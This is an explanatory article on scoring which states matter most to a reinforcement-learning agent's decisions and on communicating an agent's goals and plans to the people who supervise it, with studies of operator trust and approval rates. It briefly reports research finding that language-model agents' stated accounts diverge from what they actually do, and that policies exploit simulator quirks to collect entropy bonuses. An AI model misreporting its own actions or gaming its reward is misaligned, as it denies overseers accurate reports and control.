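# How to find the states that matter most to an agent's decisions and tell people what it intends to do

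## What a person working with an agent needs to know

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and acts in it to reach a goal. Examples include delivery robots, game-playing programs, and coding assistants that run commands on a programmer's computer. An agent can make thousands of choices in an hour, too many for anyone to follow. When a neural network makes the choices, even its developers can't read the reasons directly from the network. Two kinds of technique help people who choose, supervise or work beside agents. One finds the few situations in which the agent's choice matters most, and the other shows people what the agent is about to do and what result to expect.

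### One operator, twenty robots

In Seoul, one remote operator can oversee more than 20 delivery robots belonging to Woowa Brothers, the company behind the food delivery platform Baemin. When the service began in February 2025, an operator could manage only two or three. In *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, Lee (2026) reports the company's explanation that operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the monitoring system now gives them a specific task only when a robot needs help.

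The 99.2% is the company's own figure, and it measures distance, although the headline refers to journeys. At just over 7,000 kilometres a month, the remaining 0.8% is about 56 kilometres. Measuring by distance can understate how often a robot needs help. A road crossing is only a few metres long, so a robot that needed help at many crossings could still have a very high percentage. The figure may also leave out some help. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots in public space, describes field operators who quietly followed robots that appeared to navigate the streets alone. A count of remote interventions would not include these operators' work.

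The terms for describing what the operator needs to know come from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to collect more of them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions, which apply to a delivery robot no matter how its maker built it.

The *state* is the situation at one moment as described by the robot's inputs, including its position, its speed, the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the cyclist is not in the state. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as wait, go on or turn. The *reward* is a number that scores the immediate result, perhaps +10 for a finished delivery and −100 for a collision. The *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for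 each action, in every state. A *trajectory* is the list of states the robot passes through on its way from the store to the customer, with the action it takes in each.

Rewards often come late, so the next one is a poor guide to what to do. The *return* adds up all the rewards from a moment onward, usually with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts for 7.29. The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

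Suppose that on an empty pavement, going straight has a Q-value of 8.1 and drifting a little to the left has 8.0. At a crossing with a car approaching, waiting has a Q-value of 7 and driving on has −60. An operator should care about the crossing because the choice of action there strongly affects the outcome. Such a state is called an *important state* (many papers write "critical state"), and there are several formulas for scoring how strongly the choice matters. But a robot's Q-values are usually estimates learned in training, and they can be wrong. A badly trained robot might rate waiting and driving on as nearly equal, which would make the crossing look unimportant even though it is just as dangerous.

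### Four decisions

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who encounter agents as supervisors, operators, peers and bystanders, and point out that a person's role helps determine what they can observe and what they are responsible for. Across these roles, a person may have to decide which agent to use, when to take over from it, how to coordinate the next move with it, and whether to approve its plan.

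To choose an agent, a person needs to know how it behaves across many situations, especially those where a mistake has serious consequences. An average does not show this. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) give the example of a passenger who hears that a self-driving car has covered a million miles without causing an accident, but still has no idea which situations the car cannot handle. For their main experiment, they trained two policies to steer a car in a highway simulator. The policies crashed at similar rates, one about once in 700 time steps and the other about once in 640, but the weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle.

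Once the agent is running, someone has to judge when to take over. Huang and colleagues consider a passenger in a self-driving car who has already watched what the car does in the states its policy treats as critical. They reason that she can leave the car alone where the choice of action makes little difference, or in a dangerous state of a kind she has seen it treat as critical and handle correctly. She should take control in a dangerous state that the policy does not treat as critical. Without the earlier viewing, she could not tell these two dangerous states apart.

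In a test with 60 online participants, people who had seen ten critical states from each driving policy were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy. People who had watched a one-minute recording of each policy, or its behaviour in random states, did not make this distinction. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Participants only rated how likely they would be to take control in situations on a screen, so the test measured their judgement and not their reaction time at a real steering wheel. The operator in Seoul has a further problem because she is not watching when trouble starts. If the call for help depends on the robot's own assessment, she will get no call about a danger it fails to detect.

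A teammate needs to know the agent's next few actions in time to adjust to them. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent controls a soldier, a person controls a villager who farms, and skeletons attack everyone. The agent notifies the person that the soldier will cross a bridge because a skeleton is approaching from the south. The person can then move the villager closer, so that the soldier is free to attack the nearest skeletons and the farming continues. Without the message, the soldier and the villager might end up standing side by side, safe but not farming. This is a worked example, not an experimental result, but it shows that the message must include the reason for the action, because "crossing the bridge" alone would not tell the person which way to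 move.

To approve a plan, a person needs to see its steps, the expected result, and a warning about anything that can't be undone. Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant built on a language model that organises a user's week. The assistant may be able to move a routine appointment without asking but may need approval to cancel an important meeting. Asking about every action wears people down, and a request achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it.

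Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most manual approval with an automated check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. A rejected plan also doesn't prove that the user spotted a danger, since the user may have wanted the work done differently. Still, the gap between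 rejecting 3% of single actions and 39% of plans suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of single commands.

### One choice, or behaviour in general

An explanation of an agent's behavior can be *local*, covering one decision ("Why did the robot wait at that crossing?"), or *global*, describing the whole policy ("How does the robot behave at crossings?"). Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, adds a third kind between these two, which explains a particular sequence of actions.

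The distinction determines which technique is useful. A buyer comparing two robots needs a global description, because even a perfect explanation of one choice wouldn't help much in predicting the next thousand. A person about to step onto the same crossing as a robot needs information about that robot at that moment. Someone taking over control from an agent needs both general knowledge acquired beforehand and information about the present state.

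Miller (2018), drawing on philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes rather than the complete list, and a good answer depends on what they already believe. An operator who asks why the robot waited probably thinks that it could have gone. A list of every sensor reading would be accurate but would not help her. Gyevnar and Towers note that an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault may not help an ordinary user decide how far to trust the agent.

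### Mental models and appropriate trust

A person who has worked with an agent for a while has an idea of what it can do and how it will act, which researchers call a *mental model*. This model has to give correct predictions where the person will act on them, but it need not resemble the inside of the neural network. People improve their mental models just by watching the agent, but this can take a long time because most of what they see is uneventful.

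No mental model is complete, so people also use trust to decide when to rely on an agent. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, argues that trust guides reliance when complexity and unanticipated situations make full understanding impractical, which is normal for anyone supervising a learned policy. The review distinguishes two errors in reliance. *Misuse* is relying on automation where it is not fit for the job, and *disuse* is rejecting capabilities that it really has.

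An operator who trusts the robots too little intervenes when she need not, and is soon back to watching two or three of them. If she trusts them too much, she expects them to behave correctly in situations they cannot handle, and someone may be injured. *Appropriate trust* means relying on the agent where it acts well and not where it acts badly. Some papers use the term *calibrated trust* instead, which *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. That survey also finds that work on explainable AI has concentrated on preventing disuse and neglected overtrust. This is a serious bias, because explanations are supposed to inform people. An explanation that makes everyone trust the agent more is a success only if everyone trusted it too little before.

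Trust and reliance can also occur without each other, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that researchers often confuse them. An operator may distrust a robot but rely on it anyway because another robot needs her attention more.

A person's trust in an agent has to vary with the state, so getting the overall amount right is not enough. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, 72 people judged policies for the arcade game Pong. Almost half of the participants who had seen the policy act correctly in critical states still chose to take control when similar states came up later. Some evidence suggests that experience improves this judgement. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic analysis in which experienced users more often approved actions automatically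 but also interrupted the agent more often. This pattern is consistent with users learning when to trust the agent, though it does not establish that they interrupted at the right moments.

### Three meanings of "intention"

An agent's intention can mean its goal, its plan or the outcome it expects. A delivery robot's *goal* might be to bring an order to the customer at the north entrance. Its *plan* might be to cross at the lights, go round the construction site and stop at the entrance. Its *expected outcome* might be that the order will arrive in nine minutes and the robot will have enough charge left to return.

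A person who knows only one of these can be badly surprised by the others. The robot may have the right goal but a plan that leads through a flooded underpass, or a sound plan but a nine-minute estimate that is far too short. With language-model agents, the goal itself is often in doubt because the user states it in ordinary words. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that less human oversight leaves an agent more room to misread what the user wanted. A plain statement of the agent's goal would expose a misreading that a list of steps may hide.

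Claims about an agent's goals are also easier to check than claims about its plans. Gyevnar and Towers propose training several agents on different reward functions, so that the researcher knows which goal each agent learned to pursue. They know of no objective method for finding an agent's true sub-goal, meaning what it is working towards over the next handful of actions. Formal accounts of intention are meant to address this problem.

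### Three levels of transparency

Designers need to decide how much of this to communicate. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) offers a three-level framework adapted from Mica Endsley's account of how people keep track of a situation.

- Level 1 covers what the agent perceives and what condition it is in, such as sensor readings or an error alert.
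- Level 2 covers why it acts: its goals, its constraints and the logic of its decision. A driving assistant might explain aloud that it is adjusting its help because of bad weather.
- Level 3 covers what it will do next and what it predicts will follow. A cleaning robot might project its path onto the floor.

Intention therefore includes both goals, which belong to Level 2, and plans and expected outcomes, which belong to Level 3. A display that projects only the robot's path shows part of its intention, but not what the robot is trying to achieve.

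Li and colleagues recommend that an agent give reasons and forecasts while people are planning or uncertain, and short Level 1 cues while the work is under way, when extra information can get in the way. Newcomers to a task need the reasons and the forecast, while someone who knows it well can often infer the next action from a small cue. Their example for a passer-by is a delivery drone that beeps as it descends into a yard. The beep doesn't explain the drone's route or its reasons, but a pedestrian probably doesn't need either. Li and colleagues illustrate this design advice with scenarios and report no experiment that compares the levels.

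### Which agents the research has used

Much of the evidence comes from arcade games. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early study in which 31 students at Oregon State University watched videos of Atari games that highlighted the parts of the screen affecting the agent's choice. More recently, participants in *ReShap* (2026) predicted an agent's next action in Atari states. Many other studies use simulators, including the highway simulator of Huang and colleagues and the navigation task in *xSRL* (2024), where 270 participants received local explanations, global ones or both. Research on physical robots has concentrated more on signalling movement to people nearby.

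A game such as Pong is convenient because the agent has only a handful of actions, the screen shows nearly everything relevant, and the score defines success. A delivery robot has an incomplete view and shares the street with unpredictable people. Language-model agents, which researchers have studied since about 2023, are even less like a Pong agent. Their state may include a long conversation, a set of files and the output of several tools, an action may be any command the model can write, and there is usually no table of Q-values.

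*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well older explanation methods work on agents. Attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output, gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task but could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular failed run of a language-model agent. Checking a run's complete log against a list of possible faults worked better, and showed that losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) also builds its explanations from the log of what the agent did. There is good reason not to rely on the agent's own account, because *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found systematic mismatches in strategy games between what language-model agents say, believe and do.

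The way these experiments involve people also limits how widely their results apply. Gyevnar and Towers object that studies in this field routinely leave people out, and that those that include them often ask only for their opinions. Even the careful experiments of Huang and colleagues assume a person who already knows the task. Most adults can tell when a car should brake, but someone supervising an agent that is rewriting unfamiliar software may not recognise a critical state.

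## Score states from the agent's own values and action probabilities

People can't always recognise a critical state, so it helps to have a program rank the states. The method that needs the least computation uses numbers the agent already produces. Many agents estimate a Q-value for every available action, and many have a policy that gives each action a probability. A one-line formula converts either set of numbers into an importance score for each state in a recording, without running the agent again. The formulas look similar, but they can rank the same states differently because they are based on different assumptions about what the agent might have done instead.

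### The gap between the best and worst actions

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, wanted one trained agent to teach another. The teacher watched a beginner play and could suggest an action only a fixed number of times, so it had to save its advice for the moments that mattered. Games have calm moments, when any move will do, and tense ones, when a single move can win or lose. To tell them apart, Torrey and Taylor subtracted the lowest Q-value in a state from the highest:

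I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If all actions have the same Q-value, the choice makes no difference and the score is zero. The teacher gave advice only when the score reached a set threshold.

This formula assumes that the agent might take the worst action, which is true of a beginner, who may do anything. The formula also needs good Q-values. Torrey and Taylor took it from earlier work by Clouse, who had used it to approximate a learner's confidence. They argue that it is a better indicator of importance when the Q-values come from a teacher that has finished learning. In a half-trained agent, it may therefore measure little more than confidence.

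*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the formula to pick clips for summaries of an agent's behaviour. A summary usually shows a trained agent, which will seldom take its worst action. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because it will never consider the worst of them.

### The gap to the average, and entropy

Huang and colleagues define a critical state as one in which acting at random would turn out much worse than acting optimally. Their formula replaces the lowest Q-value with the average over all the actions, where |A| is the number of actions:

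I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a)

Comparing the best action's value with the average treats every action as an equally likely alternative, so one disastrous action among many good ones barely affects the score. Huang and colleagues, for instance, divided the continuous range of steering angles into 200 evenly spaced actions. Suppose that 199 of them have a Q-value of 10 and one has −10. The best Q-value is then 20 above the worst but only 0.1 above the average.

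Their other measure needs no Q-values. It uses the *entropy* of the action probabilities, which is a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choice:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Entropy is zero when one action has probability 1, and ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when four actions are equally likely. Huang and colleagues call a state critical when its entropy is *below* a threshold, because they assume the agent is decisive only where the choice matters.

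Low entropy means high importance, so it is easy to get the sign wrong. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses negative entropy as its importance score because its method produces no Q-values, but its printed formula gives ordinary entropy, which would rank the states backwards.

### An example with four actions

Suppose an agent has four actions and reaches three different states.

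| State | Q-values of the four actions | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.38 |
| B | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.009 |
| C | 10, 9.9, 9.8, −10 | 20 | 5.08 | 1.10 |

The entropy column requires probabilities. A *softmax* computes them from the Q-values by making each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the *temperature*. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the action with the highest Q-value. The table uses τ = 1.

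All three measures rank A last. The gap to the average and the entropy both rank B first, because B has one good action and three poor ones. Highest minus lowest ranks C first because of the action worth −10, which this agent would take less than once in a billion visits. In C, the agent is really choosing among three actions of nearly equal value, so the entropy is very close to ln 3.

Whether C should rank first depends on who might take the fourth action. An operator who takes over from a robot could choose it by mistake, so she should know about it. A buyer who wants to see how well the robot decides would learn little from a clip in which it picks one of three good actions.

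The entropy ranking in the table also depends on the temperature and the scale of the rewards. At a temperature of 10, B has an entropy of 1.31 and C has 1.23, so C becomes the most critical state by this measure too. Dividing every reward by ten while keeping the temperature at 1 would have the same effect, even though the task would be no different.

### Why an agent may look decisive everywhere

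An agent trained only to collect reward has no reason to vary its action in a given state. In state A, it should always take the action worth 10, even though the next best is worth 9.9. If it always takes the best action in each state, its entropy is zero in A, B and C. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary training may produce essentially deterministic policies, under which every state counts as critical.

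Reinforcement learning also concentrates a language model's probabilities on fewer choices. Training makes successful choices more probable, so the model tries fewer alternatives, which concentrates the probabilities further. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the entropy of a search agent's next-word probabilities fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the further entropy fell, the worse the model's calibration became, meaning that its confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. After such training, low entropy may reflect how long the agent has trained more than the state it is in.

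*Maximum-entropy training* gives the agent a reason to stay undecided where the choice doesn't matter. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ))]

where α sets how much a unit of entropy is worth. With α = 1, choosing evenly among the four actions earns a bonus of 1.39. In state A this costs the agent only 0.15 in expected return, so it is worth doing. In state B it costs 6, so the agent sticks to the best action. The best compromise is the softmax from the example, with α as the temperature. Huang and colleagues trained their driving policies in this way, using an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic, and found that the policies had meaningful critical states.

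The entropy bonus has to suit the size of the rewards. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, reports that the algorithm is particularly sensitive to reward scale, which acts as the temperature and needs tuning for each task. An entropy threshold that works for one agent is therefore unlikely to work for another.

### Why Q-values were still more reliable

Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable than entropy for identifying critical states, even with maximum-entropy training. The policy can learn to earn the entropy bonus by exploiting quirks of its environment. Their example is *action clipping*, in which the simulator reduces any command beyond the permitted range to the limit. If the steering limit is 1, commands of 1.2, 1.5 and 3 all turn the wheel fully to the right. A policy could spread its probability over all of them and have high entropy while the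 car does the same thing every time. A state that calls for an emergency swerve would then look like one in which the agent has no preference. Q-values don't have this problem, because the three commands lead to the same result and should have the same value.

But the Q-values of a maximum-entropy agent can hide a critical state, because they normally include the entropy bonuses that the agent expects to collect later. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent chooses which of two states to enter. In the good state, a tenth of the range of actions earns a reward of 1 and the rest earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The agent should enter the good state and take one of the rewarded actions. However, when α = 1, acting at random over the whole range in the bad state earns an entropy bonus that is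 ln 10, or about 2.3, larger than acting at random over the rewarded tenth in the good state. That is more than the difference of 2 in reward, and Soft Actor-Critic learned to enter the bad state.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated vehicle that was about to leave its path at high speed. The Q-values with entropy bonuses favoured an action that took it further off the path. When they trained a second network on the same experience without the bonuses, its Q-values showed that only a small region of the possible actions was any good. Although they were studying why training fails and did not score states for people to look at, their result is a good reason to calculate importance from plain Q-values, even if this means training a second network.

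### When indecision marks the important state

Some recent work on language-model agents links critical states to high entropy rather than low entropy. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. They took 294 states from 70 tasks, had the agent choose again in each state, and measured how much the final reward varied. The new choice had almost no effect in more than half of the states. It had a large effect in about 10%, and these critical states had significantly higher entropy than the others.

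The contradiction arises because the two approaches compare different sets of actions. Huang and colleagues compare the best action with everything the agent could do, while Shen and colleagues compare only the actions it is likely to choose. If a car always brakes for a pedestrian, its entropy is zero and choosing again changes nothing, so the state is not critical by Shen and colleagues' definition, however terrible it would be to drive on. A search agent that hesitates between two web pages, only one of which contains the answer, is in a critical state by that definition but not by Huang and colleagues' entropy rule.

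A supervisor may want to see two kinds of state. In the first, the agent firmly chooses one action (low entropy), which shows what it has learned and lets a person check whether the action is right. In the second, the agent hesitates (high entropy) and the outcome depends on its choice, so advice could help. Ranking states by entropy puts these two kinds at opposite ends, but harmless states can appear at either end too, because the agent may hesitate among equally good actions or always choose the same action out of habit.

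High entropy is only a rough guide to which states are critical, even in the search agents. The reported effect size means that a randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-critical one about 71% of the time. Entropy is also harder to measure in these agents, because each action is a piece of text and the possible texts can't all be listed. Shen and colleagues estimate it by sampling several actions, dividing the negative log-probability of each by the length of its text, and averaging the results. Two wordings of the same search query count as different actions, which can raise the entropy without changing what the agent does, much as clipped steering commands can.

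*DiVeR* (2026) uses the same idea in robotics. It samples several candidate movements from a robot policy that takes images and instructions as input, and measures how far apart they are in the policy's internal representation. The candidates stay close together while the arm moves through empty space and spread out just before it grasps an object.

### Weighting the gap by closeness to the goal

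A large Q-value gap shows that a mistake would be costly, but not whether the agent is getting anywhere. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, propose multiplying the gap by a measure of closeness to the goal:

I(s) = [maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)] × |V(s) / V(s_final)|

V(s) is the *value* of a state, the return the agent expects from there if it follows its policy, and s_final is the goal state. A trajectory's score is the average over its steps.

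They tested the idea on recordings collected throughout training, which included both good and bad attempts. In LunarLander, the agent has to land a simulated spacecraft within 1,000 steps. The five trajectories with the highest scores had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The five that the plain gap ranked highest averaged only 117 and ran for the full 1,000 steps, so the spacecraft was probably still hovering or wandering when time ran out. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the improvement was only 1.2 steps, from 70.0 to 68.8.

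Closeness to the goal may not be the main reason for the LunarLander result. Clifford and colleagues also tried multiplying the gap by how far the chosen action exceeded the average one, measured in standard deviations. This score uses no information about the goal, and its top five trajectories averaged 188.

The experiment tests whether a score can find good trajectories, but sorting the recordings by reward would also have found the best landings. The experiment had no human participants, so there is no evidence that the selected trajectories help anyone predict the agent or decide when to take over from it. Clifford and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is less useful for a fully trained agent, because nearly all of its trajectories are equally good.

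The weighting may even be harmful for a supervisor, because it lowers the score of states in which things are going badly. Suppose one state has a gap of 20 and a closeness of 0.1, and another has a gap of 5 and a closeness of 0.9. Their weighted scores are 2 and 4.5, so the safer state ranks first. The formula is also awkward when rewards are negative. In Acrobot each step gives a reward of −1, so the states furthest from the goal have the most negative values. Because the formula ignores the minus signs, it gives those states the largest weight.

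### Choosing a measure

If the Q-values are reliable and the agent has only a few distinct actions, the choice of score depends on which mistakes are possible. The highest Q-value minus the lowest suits situations where any action might be taken, such as when a novice may take the controls. The highest minus the average is a better default for showing how a trained agent decides, because a single terrible action affects it less.

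If many of the actions are redundant, the gap between the best and second-best actions may work better. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used highest minus lowest for a driving agent with five actions, but highest minus second-highest for a version of Pacman with nine actions, where the four diagonal ones duplicate moves up, down, left or right. In the four-action example, this second measure gives 0.1 for A, 8 for B and 0.1 for C. However, it can miss a state with two good actions. If a car can avoid a crash equally well by swerving left or right, the score is zero.

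Some agents estimate only the value of each state. Huang and colleagues suggest that a simulator can supply the missing Q-values by trying each action for one step and adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state. A robot that learned by imitating people may have no value estimates. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) trains a value network for such a robot afterwards, together with an adversary that slightly disturbs the robot's actions. The Q-value gap then shows where a small error would do the most harm.

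Entropy is a reasonable choice when only the action probabilities are available and the agent had maximum-entropy training. For an agent built on a language model, looking at both ends of the entropy ranking is safer than assuming that either end contains the important states.

None of these measures is good at finding early strategic decisions. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes one action and then follows its normal policy, so a wrong turn that it can soon correct barely lowers the value. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that in Pacman, the gap between the best and worst Q-values picked out states right next to the food, where the agent chose between eating it and moving away. Those states are poor examples of the intermediate positions a player should aim for on the way to the food.

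### Signs that the scores are wrong

**Many actions.** Adding an action can never reduce the gap between the best and worst values, and may increase it greatly. The agent's Q-value for an action it has hardly ever tried may also be arbitrary. Recording the lowest-valued action in each top-ranked state can help reveal this problem. If it is nearly always the same action, and the agent never uses it, the ranking probably reflects a bad estimate. Duplicate actions can distort the gap between the best value and the average. If state C listed its terrible action five times instead of once, its score would rise from 5.08 to 12.5, overtaking B.

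**Badly estimated values.** Q-values are inexact and, as *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, difficult to compare between agents. An agent whose rewards are ten times as large will have gaps between its Q-values ten times as large, so a threshold in raw units is meaningless across agents. Taking a fixed share of the highest-scoring states from each agent avoids this, and Huang and colleagues did so with the top 10%. Comparing the predicted Q-value of each action the agent took with the return that followed tests the estimates for those actions. The estimates for other actions can be tested directly only by making the agent take them.

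**A weak agent.** Even accurate Q-values can be misleading if the agent is bad at the task, because they reflect how well it will do if it keeps following its own policy. If a robot is going to mishandle a crossing whatever it does first, all its actions there will have similarly low values, and the crossing will rank low. Amir and Amir warn that low-quality agents might not recognise the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. Another option, following Torrey and Taylor, is to use the Q-values of a better-trained agent, if there is one. A simple check is to ask someone who knows the task to write down a few dangerous situations before seeing the ranking. If those situations come near the bottom, either the values are wrong or the agent has not learned to deal with them.

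## Score states by changing the agent's actions

An importance score based on an agent's Q-values is only as accurate as those Q-values. A more direct test is to let the agent reach a state, replace its action with a different one, let the episode continue, and measure how much return is lost. If the return stays about the same, the choice in that state made little difference. In Pong, the agent can move its paddle at random while the ball is moving towards the opponent, because it has time to get back into position, but random moves just before the ball arrives will probably lose the point.

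This test measures real consequences, but it is expensive. Each state needs at least one extra run of the episode, and usually many.

### Measuring the loss of return

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *true criticality* of a moment as the return an agent can expect to lose if it takes n random actions, starting at that moment, and then goes back to its policy:

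c(t, n) = E[return under the policy] − E[return after n random actions from time t]

Every action is equally likely, so a random choice is sometimes the action the agent would have taken anyway. If n = 1, the agent always takes its best action, and the Q-values are correct, then true criticality equals the best Q-value minus the average Q-value.

The sampling procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent up to time t and save the state of the simulator.
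2. Let the agent continue normally and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Restore the saved state, take n random actions, return control to the policy, and add up the discounted rewards again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and subtract the average from the normal return.

Suppose the normal return is 20 and five disturbed runs return 14, 20, 8, 20 and 18. The disturbed runs average 16, so the criticality is 4. Criticality is easier to interpret than entropy because it is in units of reward. If one point of reward stands for a minute saved, the random actions waste four minutes on average.

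Five runs are far too few. Two of them lost nothing and one lost 12, so the 95% confidence interval for the criticality is about −2 to 10. Grushin and colleagues do at least ten runs per moment and continue until the margin of error is at most 0.2. That would take about 2,500 runs with as much variation as in this example. If the environment involves chance, the normal return also has to be averaged over several runs.

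Each run can stop early because discounting makes distant rewards count for little. If the loss is spread evenly over time, stopping after h steps misses a fraction γʰ of it, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, keeping the missed fraction to 1% takes 459 steps (ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, rounded up). A mistake with no consequences until 1,000 steps later would barely affect the score, but an agent trained with the same discount factor would also have given those consequences little weight.

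Grushin and colleagues considered using the variance of the disturbed returns instead, which would make the normal return unnecessary. They use an example with 21 actions to show that this can mislead. In one state, the agent's choice earns 100 and all the others earn −100. In another, the actions earn −100, −90, −80 and so on up to 100. A random action lowers the return by about 190 on average in the first state and by only 100 in the second, but the second state has twice the variance.

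### Turning a slow measurement into a safety margin

True criticality takes too long to calculate while an agent is running. Grushin and colleagues needed about a week on one computer to collect the data for two agents in Pong and two in Beamrider, a shooting game. Their solution is to find out in advance how a faster score relates to true criticality, then use the faster score while the agent runs. This score was the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, or between the highest and lowest log-probabilities if the agent had no Q-values.

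They ran 1,000 episodes for each agent and chose one moment from each episode. At that moment they recorded the proxy score, which is quick to compute, and measured the true criticality of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They picked half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the full range of the proxy score, because high scores are rare. For each value of the proxy score, they estimated a limit that true criticality stays below in 95% of cases.

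The *safety margin* is the largest number of random actions for which this limit stays within the loss a user will accept. Suppose the user accepts a loss of 1. When the easily computed score is low, the limit might be 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two, 0.8 for four and 2.5 for eight, which gives a safety margin of 4. When the score is high, the limit might be 1.6 for one random action, so the margin is 0. An operator can understand a margin given as a number of random actions without knowing anything about log-probabilities.

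In a test on 200 moments not used for calibration, true criticality stayed below the limit in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. But calibration can't fix a poor score. One Pong agent won almost every point, yet its easily computed score was too low in some important states. To allow for such errors, the calibration has to make the margins smaller, which makes many safe states look dangerous.

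In Beamrider, 47% of the losses of an agent trained with the A3C algorithm occurred when its safety margin was in the lowest 5%. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of the agent's decisions could prevent about half of its losses. This is much better than chance, but no human took part in the experiment, and for an agent trained with another algorithm, APE-X, only 22% of losses occurred at such moments.

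The 47% figure also applies to one step before the agent's ship was destroyed, when it may be too late to save it, and an operator would need a much earlier warning. With an accepted loss of 1, the A3C agent's safety margin averaged 9.2 actions over whole episodes, but was 3.4 at four steps before destruction and 2.5 at one step before. The APE-X agent's margin at four steps before destruction was 4.5, only slightly below its average of 4.7.

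Like accurate Q-values, true criticality can be low in exactly the states where a weak agent needs help, because random actions can hardly make things worse. Grushin and colleagues point out that the quickly computed score can still be high in such a state, because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. This score may therefore help detect some dangers that a perfect measurement of true criticality would miss.

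### StateMask: learning which steps don't matter

Measuring every state separately wastes effort, because similar states keep coming up. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) leaves the agent's policy unchanged and trains a second neural network, the *mask network*, to recognise when the agent can act at random without changing its return. The mask network receives the current state and outputs 0 to let the agent's action go ahead or 1 to replace it with a random action.

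Training works as follows:

1. Run the agent by itself 500 times and calculate its average return.
2. Run it with the mask network switched on.
3. Adjust the mask network to bring the average return closer to the original one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the difference stops shrinking.

The aim is to minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|, where η is the average return. Never masking anything would achieve this trivially, so Cheng and colleagues add a sparsity term, a bonus proportional to how often the network masks. This encourages the network to mask every step it can without changing the return much. After training, the steps it leaves unmasked are the important ones, and a step's importance score is the probability that the network leaves it unmasked.

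However, Cheng and colleagues set the weight of the sparsity term to zero in five of their ten environments. They report that the weight had little effect on accuracy in the two games where they varied it, and that a higher weight led to more masking. With a weight of zero, training doesn't reward the network for masking harmless steps, so some of the steps it leaves unmasked may not be important.

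StateMask needs only the agent's observations and the actions it chooses, so it also works for an agent whose Q-values and probabilities are unavailable. The ten test environments were:

- CartPole and Pendulum, two simple balancing tasks, and Pong
- You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend, which are contests between simulated humanoid robots, and the strategy game StarCraft II
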